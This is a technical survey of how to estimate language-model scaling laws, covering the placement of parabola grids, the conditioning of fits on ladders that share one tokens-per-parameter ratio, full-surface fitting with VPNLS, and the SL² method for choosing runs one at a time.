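A developer doesn't know the best size in advance, so real grids are rarely centred on it. If α = β and the centre of a narrow grid is a distance d from the optimum in ln N, the fourth-order term moves the estimate towards the grid's centre by about α²d³/3. For a grid centred on three times the right token count, this changes the estimated size by about 4%. Unequal exponents add a shift of −(α − β)d²/2 in ln N, which has the same direction on either side of the optimum.

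Czech and colleagues simulated two kinds of misplacement. In one, every grid was centred on three times the best token count. In the other, the centre was right at the lowest budget and drifted steadily to three times the best token count at the highest. These are the errors in the forecast token count for the Chinchilla exponents:

| Grid reaches, each way | Centred | Threefold offset at every budget | Drift to threefold |
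|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
| 4× | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| 8× | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| 16× | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |

Drift causes larger forecast errors than a constant offset, although most of the drifting grids are closer to the optimum. It changes the growth exponent, so the error increases with the distance of the forecast. On the surface with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, drift on the narrowest grid made the forecast 35% too high. The error in the bottom row is near zero only because the errors from width and misplacement happen to cancel.

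A developer can easily introduce drift by accident by reusing the same list of model sizes at every budget. The centre of the grid then stays fixed while the optimal model size grows by a factor of about 100 over four orders of magnitude of compute. Centring the grids with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 when the true one is 0.5 would produce an eightfold drift over the same range. Czech and colleagues saw signs of both misplacement and drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, though they judged this by eye.

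### How wide the grid should be

The simulations had no noise, and without noise the narrowest centred grid is always best. Real runs are noisy, and their loss curves are shallow near the minimum. With the original Chinchilla constants at 10^20 FLOP, doubling or halving the best model size raises the loss by only about 0.8%. If the noise is 0.5%, the curvature estimated from 15 runs on a twofold grid is only about twice its standard error, so the fit locates the minimum poorly. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which concerns models that generate the sprays of particles produced in collisions, reports that its curves didn't resolve the best size well because they were flat and had no clear rise on the small-model side.

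For a centred grid, the error from noise in the estimated ln N* is about

σ/[g(α + β)√(nm₂)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in loss, n is the number of runs on the curve and m₂ is the average of u². This error shrinks as 1/w, whereas the bias grows as w². The total squared error is smallest when the squared bias is half the variance.

For Czech and colleagues' 75 runs, with 0.5% noise and the original Chinchilla constants, the best grid for a forecast at 10^24 FLOP extends about tenfold each way. Noise then adds an error of about 5% and bias about 4%. A fourfold grid has an error of 8% from noise and 1% from bias, while a hundredfold grid has 2% from noise and 16% from bias. Halving the noise reduces the best width, w, by only a fifth. If α − β were 0.31, with the same curvature and noise, the best grid would extend a little under fourfold each way.

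### What the errors cost

The flat bottom that makes the best size hard to find also makes small errors cheap. If the estimated ln N* is wrong by δ, the extra loss is about ½g(α + β)δ². Along the best split of compute, loss falls by g for each unit of ln C, so the fraction of compute wasted is about

½(α + β)δ².

When the exponents add up to 0.62, a 5% error in model size wastes less than 0.1% of the compute, and a 60% error wastes about 7%.

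Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 runs off Meta's published graph and extrapolated to the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The optimal token count they estimated with parabolas was about 60% higher than the one they got by fitting the full Chinchilla form to the same runs. If the full fit is right, training on the higher token count would waste 6.5% of the compute. They value that waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

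Nobody trained both versions to see which was better. In a simulated Llama 3 experiment with twofold grids and a threefold drift, the waste was only 0.2%, so the misplacement Czech and colleagues assumed explains little of the gap. Filtering the real runs explained more. After they removed runs that lay much further from the minimum on one side than the other, and whole budgets whose curvature was not clearly positive, the two methods almost agreed. On the Chinchilla runs, the same filters reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%, but the methods still disagreed by a large amount.

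The waste may be larger for models that handle several kinds of data, because their exponents can be further apart. In simulations with twofold grids and a threefold drift, the waste was 8.0% for a model of audio and text and 10.1% for a sparse multimodal model.

### Fitting the whole surface

Czech and colleagues recommend replacing the parabolas with a fit of all five constants in the Chinchilla form. Such fits have a reputation for instability because a search over five constants can stop early or settle on a poor solution. Their method, VPNLS (variable projection with non-negative least squares), uses the fact that the formula is linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed:

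1. Choose a pair of values for α and β.
2. Find the best non-negative E, A and B for that pair by least squares.
3. Repeat over a grid of pairs, for example 32 by 32, and refine the best pair with a local search.

The search therefore has two dimensions instead of five. In one example, this reduced the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. On noise-free data, VPNLS recovered all five constants almost exactly.

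They also compared methods on 9,216 noisy datasets with very unequal exponents and drifting grids. The worst error in the growth exponent for model size was 716% with parabolas, 44% with Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure for fitting the surface, and 34% with VPNLS. The test was severe, since some datasets had only two budgets or four runs per curve, and the noise in loss was between 0.05 and 0.2, compared with an estimated range of about 0.01 to 0.05 in real experiments. But parabolas also did worse under ideal conditions. With equal exponents, centred grids and realistic noise, their estimates of the growth exponent had about eight times the variance of those from the surface fits. Each parabola has three constants of its own, while a surface fit uses five for all the budgets together.

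Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, keep a separate curve for each budget but change its shape. They argue on theoretical grounds that both exponents are one third, and fit aN^(−1/3) + bN^(1/3) + L₀. This curve has three constants, like a parabola, and its lowest point is at N = (a/b)^(3/2). On the Chinchilla runs, they found that the best size grew as C^0.51. If both exponents are one third, the curve has the right shape wherever the grid lies, so misplacing the grid causes no bias. If the exponents differ, even a centred grid gives a shift of about (α − β)w²/10.

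### The case for narrow parabolas

Czech and colleagues assumed in all their simulations that the Chinchilla form is exactly true, and they list this among the study's limitations. A surface fit uses runs far from the optimum to locate the optimum, so it depends on that assumption much more than a parabola fitted on a moderate grid does.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the loss from neighbouring runs in Farseer, a published set of 404 runs, without choosing a scaling law. The slopes implied that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls with compute, roughly as C^(−0.14), whereas the fitted Chinchilla form implied that it rises slightly, as C^0.03. They proposed a different law, L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, which gave an exponent of −0.11, closer to the estimate from the slopes. One order of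 magnitude beyond the data, the best ratios under the two laws differed by a factor of about ten. If the new law is right, a developer who followed the Chinchilla fit there would waste over a third of the compute. VPNLS would not prevent this, because it only finds the best constants for the formula the developer supplies.

The choice between these two laws hardly affects the parabola method. Raising the bracket to a power k doesn't move the lowest point of an equal-compute curve or change the ratio of the cubic to the quadratic term, so the shift is still (α − β)w²/10, with the new law's exponents. With the values fitted to the Farseer runs, α = 0.32 and β = 0.39, a centred tenfold grid underestimates the best size by about 4%.

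Surface fits can be ambiguous even when the formula is right. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that matched the runs in four published ladders at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. At 300 times the largest training compute, those fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Imperfect searches caused part of the spread, and a method like VPNLS may reduce that part. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of about 75. These results concern forecasts of loss, so they don't show that estimates of the best model size are equally uncertain. Parabolas avoid the problem only because they don't estimate the floor E, so a developer who needs a loss forecast must estimate E some other way.

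A sensible way to choose model size is to fit a parabola at each compute budget, using a grid of sizes that extends four- to tenfold on either side of its centre and moving the centre with each budget. A minimum near the edge of a grid is a reason to train more sizes on that side. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) instead clips the estimated optimum to the observed range of sizes, which prevents absurd values but can introduce drift if only some budgets are clipped. The study also estimates the best size from the lowest loss on any training curve at each budget. It treats agreement between the two estimates as a sensitivity check because both use the same runs.

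A surface fit to the same runs is another check, and a large disagreement, like the one for Llama 3, is a reason to check the centring before training anything large. Equal-compute curves suit a surface fit because a grid that extends tenfold each way in N covers a 10,000-fold range of token-to-parameter ratios. Runs at a single ratio can leave the fit ill-conditioned, as *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains.

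## Runs that share one ratio of tokens to parameters

Many developers train every model in a ladder at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often 20, because this takes less compute than equal-compute curves. Chinchilla was trained at exactly this ratio, with 1.4 trillion tokens and 70 billion parameters, and *Agentic Large Language Models* gives D ≈ 20N as the resulting rule of thumb. Such a ladder shows how loss falls when model size and data grow together, but it gives very little information about how much each contributes. A developer needs that information to predict the loss at any other ratio.

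The calculations below are original unless attributed to a source.

### Why the two terms rise and fall together

If every run has k tokens per parameter, then D = kN and the Chinchilla form becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β.

Both terms are now powers of N, with similar exponents. The table gives their values for the original Chinchilla constants and 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Data term's share of the two |
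|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.69 | 1.95 | 53% |
| 100 million | 0.77 | 1.02 | 57% |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 60% |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 63% |

The sum of the two terms falls by a factor of eight over this range, but the data term's share of it rises by only ten percentage points. A fit has to separate the terms using that small change in share.

If the exponents are equal, the share doesn't change. Suppose both exponents are 0.3, and the size and data terms are each 0.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters. A rival fit that sets the size term to 0.6 and the data term to 0.2 predicts the same loss for every model on the ladder, so the developer couldn't find out which fit was right by adding any number of runs at 20 tokens per parameter. At 400 tokens per parameter, however, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss is 0.56 above the floor under the true law and 0.68 under the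 rival.

### The condition number and the combined coefficient

Joshua Kricheli and colleagues analyse this problem in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. They start with how much each predicted loss changes when one constant changes slightly:

1. For A, the change is N^(−α). Listing this value for every run gives the column for A.
2. For B, the change is D^(−β), which at a single ratio equals k^(−β) × N^(−α) × N^(α−β).
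3. The column for B is therefore the column for A multiplied by a constant and by N^(α−β). With the original gap of 0.06 between the exponents, that last factor grows by only 15% when N grows tenfold.
4. Raising A and lowering B in the right proportion leaves every predicted loss almost unchanged.

The condition number for A and B depends on the smallest curvature of the squared error, which depends on how much N^(α−β) varies between runs. When α and β are close, the variance of N^(α−β) is about (α − β)² times the variance of log N. The condition number therefore grows as 1/(α − β)², so halving the gap between the exponents quadruples it. Kricheli and colleagues give a condition number between 1,000 and 10,000 for the original Chinchilla exponents and the 14 model sizes in their experiments. A wider range of model sizes helps, but less than one might expect, because the variance is weighted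 mostly towards the smallest models.

Estimating the exponents as well makes the problem worse. In their numerical calculations, the condition number for all five constants grew as the inverse sixth power of the gap. Changing the loss function used for fitting doesn't generally help, because the columns stay nearly proportional.

A single-ratio ladder can still identify a simpler law. Setting β equal to α gives

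L = E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = A + B/k^α.

Three different model sizes are enough to determine ψ, α and E. At the original exponents, the calculated confidence interval for A in the full law is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ in the reduced law. The theorem guarantees only that this ratio is at least 0.16.

### How far apart the ratios should be

A second ratio separates the terms because it changes the amount of data at a fixed model size. Suppose a developer trains the same set of model sizes at each of several ratios. Kricheli and colleagues show that, when the exponents are nearly equal, the condition number for A and B stays below a chosen target κ if

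variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + average of k^(−2β))²/κ,

with the variance and average taken over the ratios. They set κ to 100, which allows the uncertainty in one combination of A and B to be about ten times that in another.

Their example has 20 runs, half at k = 20 tokens per parameter and half at k = 400. With β = 0.28, the values of k^(−β) are 0.432 and 0.187. The variance of k^(−β) across the runs is 0.0151, which is above the threshold of 0.0123, so the design passes. Replacing 400 with 100 reduces the variance to 0.0061 and raises the threshold to 0.0128, so that design fails.

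This test is only a screen because it treats N^(α−β) as 1. Across the ten model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues used for training, N^(α−β) averages about 2.7, which brings the column for B closer in size to the column for A. With these model sizes, the exact condition number for ratios of 20 and 100 is 80, so the design that failed the screen passes the exact check, which Kricheli and colleagues use to decide.

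The table compares four designs on those ten sizes. The values in the last column apply when each design has the same number of runs and E, α and β are known.

| Tokens per parameter | Condition number from the screen | Exact condition number | Standard error of A, relative to 20 and 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 only | Infinite | About 2,000 | 8 |
| 20 and 100 | 208 | 80 | 1.7 |
| 1 and 5 | 88 | 148 | 1.7 |
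| 20 and 400 | 82 | 27 | 1 |

Ratios of 1 and 5 determine A as well as ratios of 20 and 100 do, because both pairs have a fivefold spread. Yet 1 and 5 pass the screen but fail the exact check, while 20 and 100 do the opposite. The condition number depends on the units, so counting tokens in billions would change it without changing the information in the runs. The threshold of 100 is therefore a rough guide, and a developer would do better to compare designs by the standard error of whatever they want to predict.

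#### The two-ratio recipe

Kricheli and colleagues turn the test into a procedure:

1. Choose the lower ratio and take a value of β from earlier fits.
2. Calculate the smallest upper ratio that passes the screen. For a lower ratio of 20, it is about 13 times as high if β is 0.28 and 20 times as high if β is 0.40.
3. Train half the runs at each ratio, with model sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
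4. Calculate the exact condition number of the planned runs before training them.

The last step requires guessing the gap between the exponents α and β. In a version of the example with sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters and β = 0.35, ratios of 20 and 100 give a condition number of 55 if α is 0.41, but 203 if α is also 0.35. With ratios of 20 and 400, the condition numbers are 21 and 86, so this pair passes in both cases.

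The 20 runs for the safer pair of ratios, 20 and 400, take about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, 95% of it at the higher ratio, compared with 1.1 × 10^21 for ratios of 20 and 100. Ratios of 1 and 20 would determine A as precisely as 20 and 400 with a twentieth of the compute, because the higher ratio is again 20 times the lower, but only if the law still describes models trained on so little data. As with Box and Draper's straight line, the widest spread reduces the error from noise the most but relies most heavily on the formula.

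Two ratios also give little chance to detect a wrong formula, since each model size has only two token counts. Kricheli and colleagues recommend a third ratio when the budget allows, so that the developer can check the residuals. Adding a middle ratio of 89 to the example lowers the variance of k^(−β) enough to fail the screen, although the exact condition number is still only 29.

Kricheli and colleagues prove that the columns for A and B are exactly proportional if D^(−β) is a fixed multiple of N^(−α), even if every run has a different ratio of tokens to parameters. A compute-optimal ladder meets this condition because the best split of compute makes αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β. So if a developer trains each model on its optimal number of tokens, the runs can't separate A from B, however different the exponents are.

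#### Published ladders

Kricheli and colleagues applied the screen to 24 published designs, and 11 passed. Three of the 13 that failed had only one ratio. The Chinchilla runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.036 to 341.

Nine of the ten designs that failed despite having several ratios failed only mildly, with condition numbers between 120 and 380. One was the ladder for OLMo, an open family of language models. This ladder had ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200, yet it predicted the task loss of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, at ratios of 571 and 385, to within about 5% and 7% respectively. The failure is more worrying when a recommendation depends on separating the effect of model size from that of data, as in the MiniCPM study, which recommended 192 tokens per parameter from runs with ratios of 10 to 60.

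Passing the test doesn't make the constants correct either. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla form to the code loss of the Farseer runs, first on the full grid and then on an L-shaped subset. Both A and B were about three times as large in the second fit. The differences were well outside the stated uncertainties, which suggests that the formula caused part of them.

### The experiments with small models

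Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text: C4 and RedPajama (web pages), Wikipedia, peS2o (academic papers) and Cosmopedia (synthetic educational text). They compared two designs of 120 runs, each with ten model sizes:

- The fan used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter.
- The grid combined each model size with 12 token counts from about 10 million to 276 million.

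They fitted four laws to each design: the Chinchilla form, a version of it that allows for repeated data, Jared Kaplan and colleagues' law, and a law by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol that places a floor and both terms inside one power. They then predicted the loss of held-out runs with larger models or more tokens.

The grid gave better predictions than the fan in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On the held-out runs, the average R² (the share of the variation in loss that the predictions explain) was 0.932 for the grid and 0.837 for the fan. On each design's own training runs, however, R² was higher for the fan (0.985) than for the grid (0.953).

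The 1,500 comparisons consist of 50 combinations of text, law and training epoch, each with 30 random starts for the curve-fitting program. They all use the same underlying models, so they are not independent experiments. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. That result is consistent, but the experiment can't show how much it would vary if the researchers trained the models again.

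The comparison also tests a narrow range of ratios against a wide one, not only one ratio against many. The fan covered a fivefold range, whereas the grid ran from about 0.2 to 55 tokens per parameter. Some held-out runs had ratios as high as 60, far outside the fan but close to the edge of the grid. The grid won 98.7% of comparisons on held-out runs away from the fan. On those just beyond the fan's largest models and highest ratios, it won 72.1% overall but about half for Wikipedia and RedPajama.

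The choice of design strongly affected the recommended model size. For Wikipedia, one fan fit implied that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.36, while the corresponding grid fit implied C^0.68. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 12 times larger according to the fan fit and 110 times larger according to the grid fit. The grid fit's exponent isn't reliable either, because its fitted loss floor was zero.

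These models differ greatly from those developers want to forecast. Between 67% and 99% of their parameters were in the embedding and unembedding layers, and some had only one layer between them. In a small preliminary test with ratios from 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, closer to normal practice, the grid did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance.

### Smaller budgets and larger models

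In a stricter comparison, Kricheli and colleagues gave the grid and the fan the same number of runs for each of the 4,095 possible choices from the 12 fan ratios. They counted how often the grid did better when the fan's ratios failed the conditioning test, averaging over a wide range of thresholds.

| Law | C4 | RedPajama | Wikipedia | Cosmopedia | peS2o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 77.1% | 78.6% | 88.0% | 51.8% | 47.1% |
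| Droppo-Elibol | 62.2% | 67.2% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 46.2% |
| Kaplan | 92.4% | 87.2% | 79.8% | 72.4% | 71.0% |

The grid has almost no advantage on Cosmopedia and peS2o for two of the three laws, so with equal numbers of runs it is not a reliable improvement for every kind of text.

Kricheli and colleagues also reanalysed ten public releases, some of which include models with billions of parameters. Within each release, they compared subsets of runs whose ratios were within a factor of two of one another with two-dimensional subsets of the same size. They tested both kinds of subset on the runs with the highest and lowest ratios. The two-dimensional subsets did better in 47% of comparisons on the five releases of fully trained models, which contain 984 runs, and in 50% on all ten releases.

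These averages include many pairs whose two subsets were similarly conditioned. On the five fully trained releases, the narrow subset's relative error rose by 40% for each tenfold improvement in the other subset's margin on the spread test, with a 95% interval from 24% to 52%. On all ten releases, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from −10% to 21%. For groups of models centred at 1 billion parameters or more, both intervals included zero.

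The analysis involved many choices, and Kricheli and colleagues amended their protocol six times, four of them after seeing results. They published the changes. Their reanalysis doesn't establish that two-dimensional designs predict better at the sizes that matter most to developers, and it doesn't test ladders with exactly one ratio, for which the theoretical case is strongest.

### Noise and the wrong formula

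Ill-conditioning increases the variance of the fit. Even if the Chinchilla form is exactly true, noise can produce many near-optimal fits that agree along the ladder but diverge elsewhere. Repeating every run would slowly reduce this variance but leave the condition number unchanged. Misspecification instead causes bias.

The results for the Kaplan law show the difference. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the formula as

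L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D),

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are constants. Jared Kaplan and colleagues chose this form partly because they expected overfitting to shrink as 1/D in large datasets. At a fixed ratio, the second term inside the bracket falls as 1/N and the first as about 1/N^0.8, using their published exponents. That gap of 0.2 is larger than Chinchilla's 0.06, so the terms are easier to separate.

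The Kaplan law was the best conditioned of the three laws that Kricheli and colleagues compared on this measure, but it gave the worst predictions away from the fan. Its average R² there was 0.50, compared with 0.78 for the Chinchilla form. The calculated error from noise was almost the same for both laws (0.049 for Kaplan and 0.048 for Chinchilla), but the actual errors were 0.366 and 0.242. Kricheli and colleagues attribute the Kaplan law's poor result to bias. Part of that bias came from fits in which the optimiser never moved N_c and D_c from their starting values.

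By the same figures, noise accounts for about 2% of the Kaplan law's squared error and 4% of the Chinchilla form's. These percentages are rough because the noise calculation replaces each curve with a linear approximation. They still suggest that bias caused most of the error for both laws, and that the grid did well mainly because its runs covered more of the target region. That explanation is closer to Box and Draper's reason for spreading runs than to the argument about proportional columns.

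The budget-matched test supports the same conclusion. For the Chinchilla form with its original constants, Kricheli and colleagues calculated that the grid had lower variance than fans of two or more ratios in only 5% of valid comparisons. The grid won far more often than that, and they acknowledge that variance alone doesn't explain the result.

A developer can partly distinguish the two problems before doing more runs. If refitting with different random starts or slightly perturbed losses greatly changes A and B but not the fit along the ladder, the design needs another ratio. If the residuals follow a consistent pattern across sizes or ratios, the formula needs re-examining, and adding a ratio may only make the misfit clearer.

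### When one ratio is enough

None of this matters much if the target model will have the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the ladder. The developer then needs only the combined coefficient ψ, the exponent and the floor, and has no reason to separate the effect of model size from the effect of data.

Merging two slightly different power laws into one adds little bias. Suppose the original Chinchilla law is exact and a developer fits the reduced law to noise-free losses at 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, all with 20 tokens per parameter. The forecast is 0.1% too high at 10 billion parameters and 0.3% too high at 100 billion, which takes 10,000 times the compute of the largest fitted run. Noise in the estimated floor would usually cause a larger error.

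Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained the DataDecide suite of models at 100 tokens per parameter to compare datasets. Kricheli and colleagues report that a law with compute as its only variable predicted the 1-billion-parameter results with a relative error of 6.5%, while a five-constant law in parameters (N) and tokens (D) had an error of 230.8%. The five-constant law can describe more kinds of sets of runs, but the DataDecide runs all shared one ratio, so they gave no information for fitting its extra constants.

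A single ratio also suits tests of changes to a training recipe, as long as the final model will use that ratio. A change that makes better use of scarce data might look valuable at 20 tokens per parameter but have little effect at 400.

Many developers now plan for high ratios, because a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter costs less to run after release. Developers who have settled on a ratio of 400 can train the whole ladder at that ratio and fit the reduced law. Each run then takes 20 times as much compute as training a model of the same size at 20 tokens per parameter.

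*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), by Samir Gadre and colleagues, describes a cheaper approach. They assumed that the two exponents were equal and rewrote the Chinchilla form in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))/C^η,

where η is half the shared exponent. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor then follows parallel lines in compute, one for each ratio. They saw this pattern in models with 11 to 411 million parameters at ratios from 20 to 640.

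Runs at one ratio fix the height of only one line, so separating a from b requires at least one run at another ratio. Gadre and colleagues used four runs at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. This design has a condition number of 94 if both ratios count equally, which narrowly passes the spread test, and 108 if each run is weighted separately, as Kricheli and colleagues do, which narrowly fails. Because only one run is at the higher ratio, a poorly tuned learning rate in that run would shift the forecast for every overtrained model.

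## Choosing runs one at a time under a compute budget

A developer can use the results of finished runs to help choose the next one, rather than fixing the whole ladder in advance. Several methods published in 2026 automate this choice, but most developers still rely on rules of thumb.

The calculations below are original unless attributed to a source.

### Rules of thumb

The most thoroughly tested rules come from Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the conference version of their 2024 study. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to subsets of 485 published models. In each family they set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla form to smaller ones, and measured the percentage error in the predicted loss. Assuming instead that the largest model would match the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%.

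Their main recommendations are:

- Drop checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens, when the loss is unstable. For OPT and Pythia, two open model families, this cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.
- Train about five models, and vary their size instead of repeating one size with new seeds.
- Prefer larger models, but don't depend on any one of them. The four smallest models were enough for errors below 10% in the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, whereas a single unusual model could spoil a forecast for Pythia.
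- If the budget allows, train the target model itself for 30% of its run and extrapolate its own loss curve.

Two observations support Choshen and colleagues' proposed 4% limit on accuracy. Published reruns with new seeds differ by up to 3.5%, and the team found no widely adopted model change that rested on a gain of less than 4%.

Box and Draper's and Huber's designs address how to space the model sizes. Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated scales to be far more informative than many nearby ones. When they compared normalization layers, they fitted each law to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million.

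The two pieces of advice suit different kinds of data. Choshen and colleagues worked with one run per size, so they needed several sizes to average out the noise. Lourie and colleagues took the best of at least 128 configurations at each size, which leaves much less error at each point. They still need the third scale to detect curvature.

Choshen and colleagues also considered whether the Chinchilla form was wrong. Across model families, three combinations of its five constants accounted for 99.49% of the variation, and log A rose almost linearly with α. They suggest that the true law may have fewer free constants. Poorly determined fits could produce the same pattern, because raising A and α together barely changes the predicted loss at typical model sizes.

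### How SL² chooses the next run

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a method called SL², short for "Scaling Laws, Spend Less". The developer supplies a formula, a pool of possible runs with the compute each needs, a total compute budget, and a target region that would take too much compute to explore. SL² then searches for the runs that most reduce uncertainty about the loss in the target region.

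The method starts with the cheapest runs in the pool, 2.5 for each constant in the formula. It then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Fit the formula to all the results so far from 64 different starting points. The searches often end at different local best fits, which Li and colleagues call basins.
2. Group the fits that make nearly the same predictions for the target region, and keep the best-fitting member of each group.
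3. Approximate the uncertainty around each remaining fit with a normal distribution, and give more weight to fits that match the observed runs better.
4. Score every affordable run in the pool, train the model with the highest score, and add its result to the data.

The uncertainty in step 4 has two parts. The within-fit part is the variance of each fit's predictions, averaged over the target region and weighted across fits. The between-fit part is the weighted average squared distance between each fit's predictions and the mean prediction of all the fits.

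Suppose two fits have equal weight and predict losses of 1.90 and 2.00 at the target, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The within-fit variance is 0.0009 and the between-fit variance is 0.0025. A run for which both fits predict the same loss can't show which one is right. Suppose instead that they predict 2.30 and 2.34 for a run, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, including measurement noise. That run would remove about 93% of the between-fit variance on average, even if neither fit's prediction at the target changed.

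For a single fit and a single target point, a run at x reduces the within-fit part by

[covariance of the predictions at x and at the target]² / (σ² + variance of the prediction at x).

A run is therefore valuable if its result is closely tied to the target prediction and noise doesn't obscure it. The score for each run is

(expected fall in the within-fit part + expected fall in the between-fit part) / cost^0.4.

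With the exponent of 0.4, a run that uses 100 times as much compute as another must reduce the uncertainty 6.3 times as much to get the same score. Li and colleagues also tried other exponents. At the middle of three budgets, the average R² on their benchmark was 0.69 with an exponent of 0.25 and 0.68 with 0.4. It fell to 0.55 with an exponent of 1, because too much of the budget went to runs that used little compute, and to 0.36 when the score ignored compute use.

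This is surprising if noise is the only source of error. The earlier rule for dividing repeats between small and large runs equalises the reduction in variance per unit of compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Lower exponents favour larger runs, and may do better because SL² looks only one run ahead and can't repeat a run, or because larger runs also reduce bias.

Choosing a run takes little computing. On the benchmark's largest pool, each decision took 1.26 seconds on average, mostly for refitting the formula.

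### Results on 65 scaling laws

Li and colleagues tested SL² on eight tasks with 65 scaling laws in total. The tasks cover hyperparameters, data mixtures, vocabulary size, repeated data, sparse models and other choices. All the runs already existed, so "training" a model meant revealing its recorded result. The target regions contained larger runs that used more compute, and no method could select them.

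They compared SL² with three simple rules: choosing runs at random, choosing the cheapest, and choosing at random with a preference for cheap runs. They also adapted two classical criteria:

- D-optimality chooses the run that most reduces the joint uncertainty of the formula's constants.
- V-optimality chooses the run that most reduces the average variance of predictions in the target region. For a polynomial, a single target and equal costs, it leads to Hoel and Levine's design.

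Both criteria used only the best current fit, with the same cost exponent and initial runs as SL². The next table shows the published results averaged over the eight tasks. An R² of 0 means the predictions were no better than predicting the average loss in the target region. Li and colleagues clipped R² at −1.

| Method | Lowest budget | Middle budget | Highest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
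| Cheapest | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Random, favouring cheap runs | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| D-optimality | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimality | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The budgets for six tasks were 1%, 5% and 10% of the compute needed to run the whole pool. They were 20%, 35% and 50% for data mixtures and sparsity, where runs vary less in compute. The claim that SL² often approaches the full-data result with about 10% of the total compute therefore does not apply to those two tasks.

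Most of the improvement over simple rules comes from aiming at the target region, which V-optimality also does. Keeping several fits adds 0.04 to the average R² at the lowest budget and about 0.01 at the other two. Each cell of the table gives the R² for one task at the three budgets, in order.

| Task | V-optimality | SL² | Fit to all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | −0.70, −0.06, 0.18 | −0.66, 0.00, 0.22 | 0.04 |
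| Data mixture | 0.57, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.64, 0.89, 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Parallel copies of an input | −1.00, 0.69, 0.99 | −1.00, 0.77, 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Number of experts | 0.67, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.59, 0.65, 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Repeated data | 0.58, 0.83, 0.85 | 0.73, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Sparsity | 0.12, 0.39, 0.51 | 0.31, 0.44, 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Farseer (size and data) | 0.67, 0.87, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.91 |

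V-optimality did better than SL² on the experts and Farseer tasks at the lowest budget, and on data mixtures and experts at the middle budget. At the highest budget, SL² matched or beat V-optimality on every task, by at most 0.04. Both failed on parallel copies at the 1% budget, which is less compute than the initial runs use.

SL² helps most when several fits match the low-compute runs but predict different losses at the target. Li and colleagues fitted one law about learning rate and batch size to the 12% of runs that used the least compute, starting the fit from 2,048 different points. The solutions formed separate clusters, and those with low error on the low-compute runs did not reliably have low error on the high-compute ones. On this law, SL² reached an R² of 0.71 within 5% of the budget, compared with 0.57 for V-optimality and 0.16 for D-optimality.

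Li and colleagues also removed each part of the score in turn. Removing the within-fit part generally hurt results more, especially for repeated data, experts, Farseer, and learning rate and batch size. Removing the between-fit part sometimes made almost no difference. For sparsity at the lowest budget, R² fell from 0.31 to −0.07 without the within-fit part and to 0.08 without the between-fit part. At the middle budget, removing the between-fit part hurt more, with R² falling from 0.44 to 0.33, compared with 0.37 without the within-fit part.

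### Why a subset can beat all the data

At the highest budget, SL² had an average R² of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the same formulas fitted to every run in the pool. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of result to misspecification. If low-compute runs follow a slightly different trend, including them pulls the curve away from the high-compute runs that the developer wants to predict.

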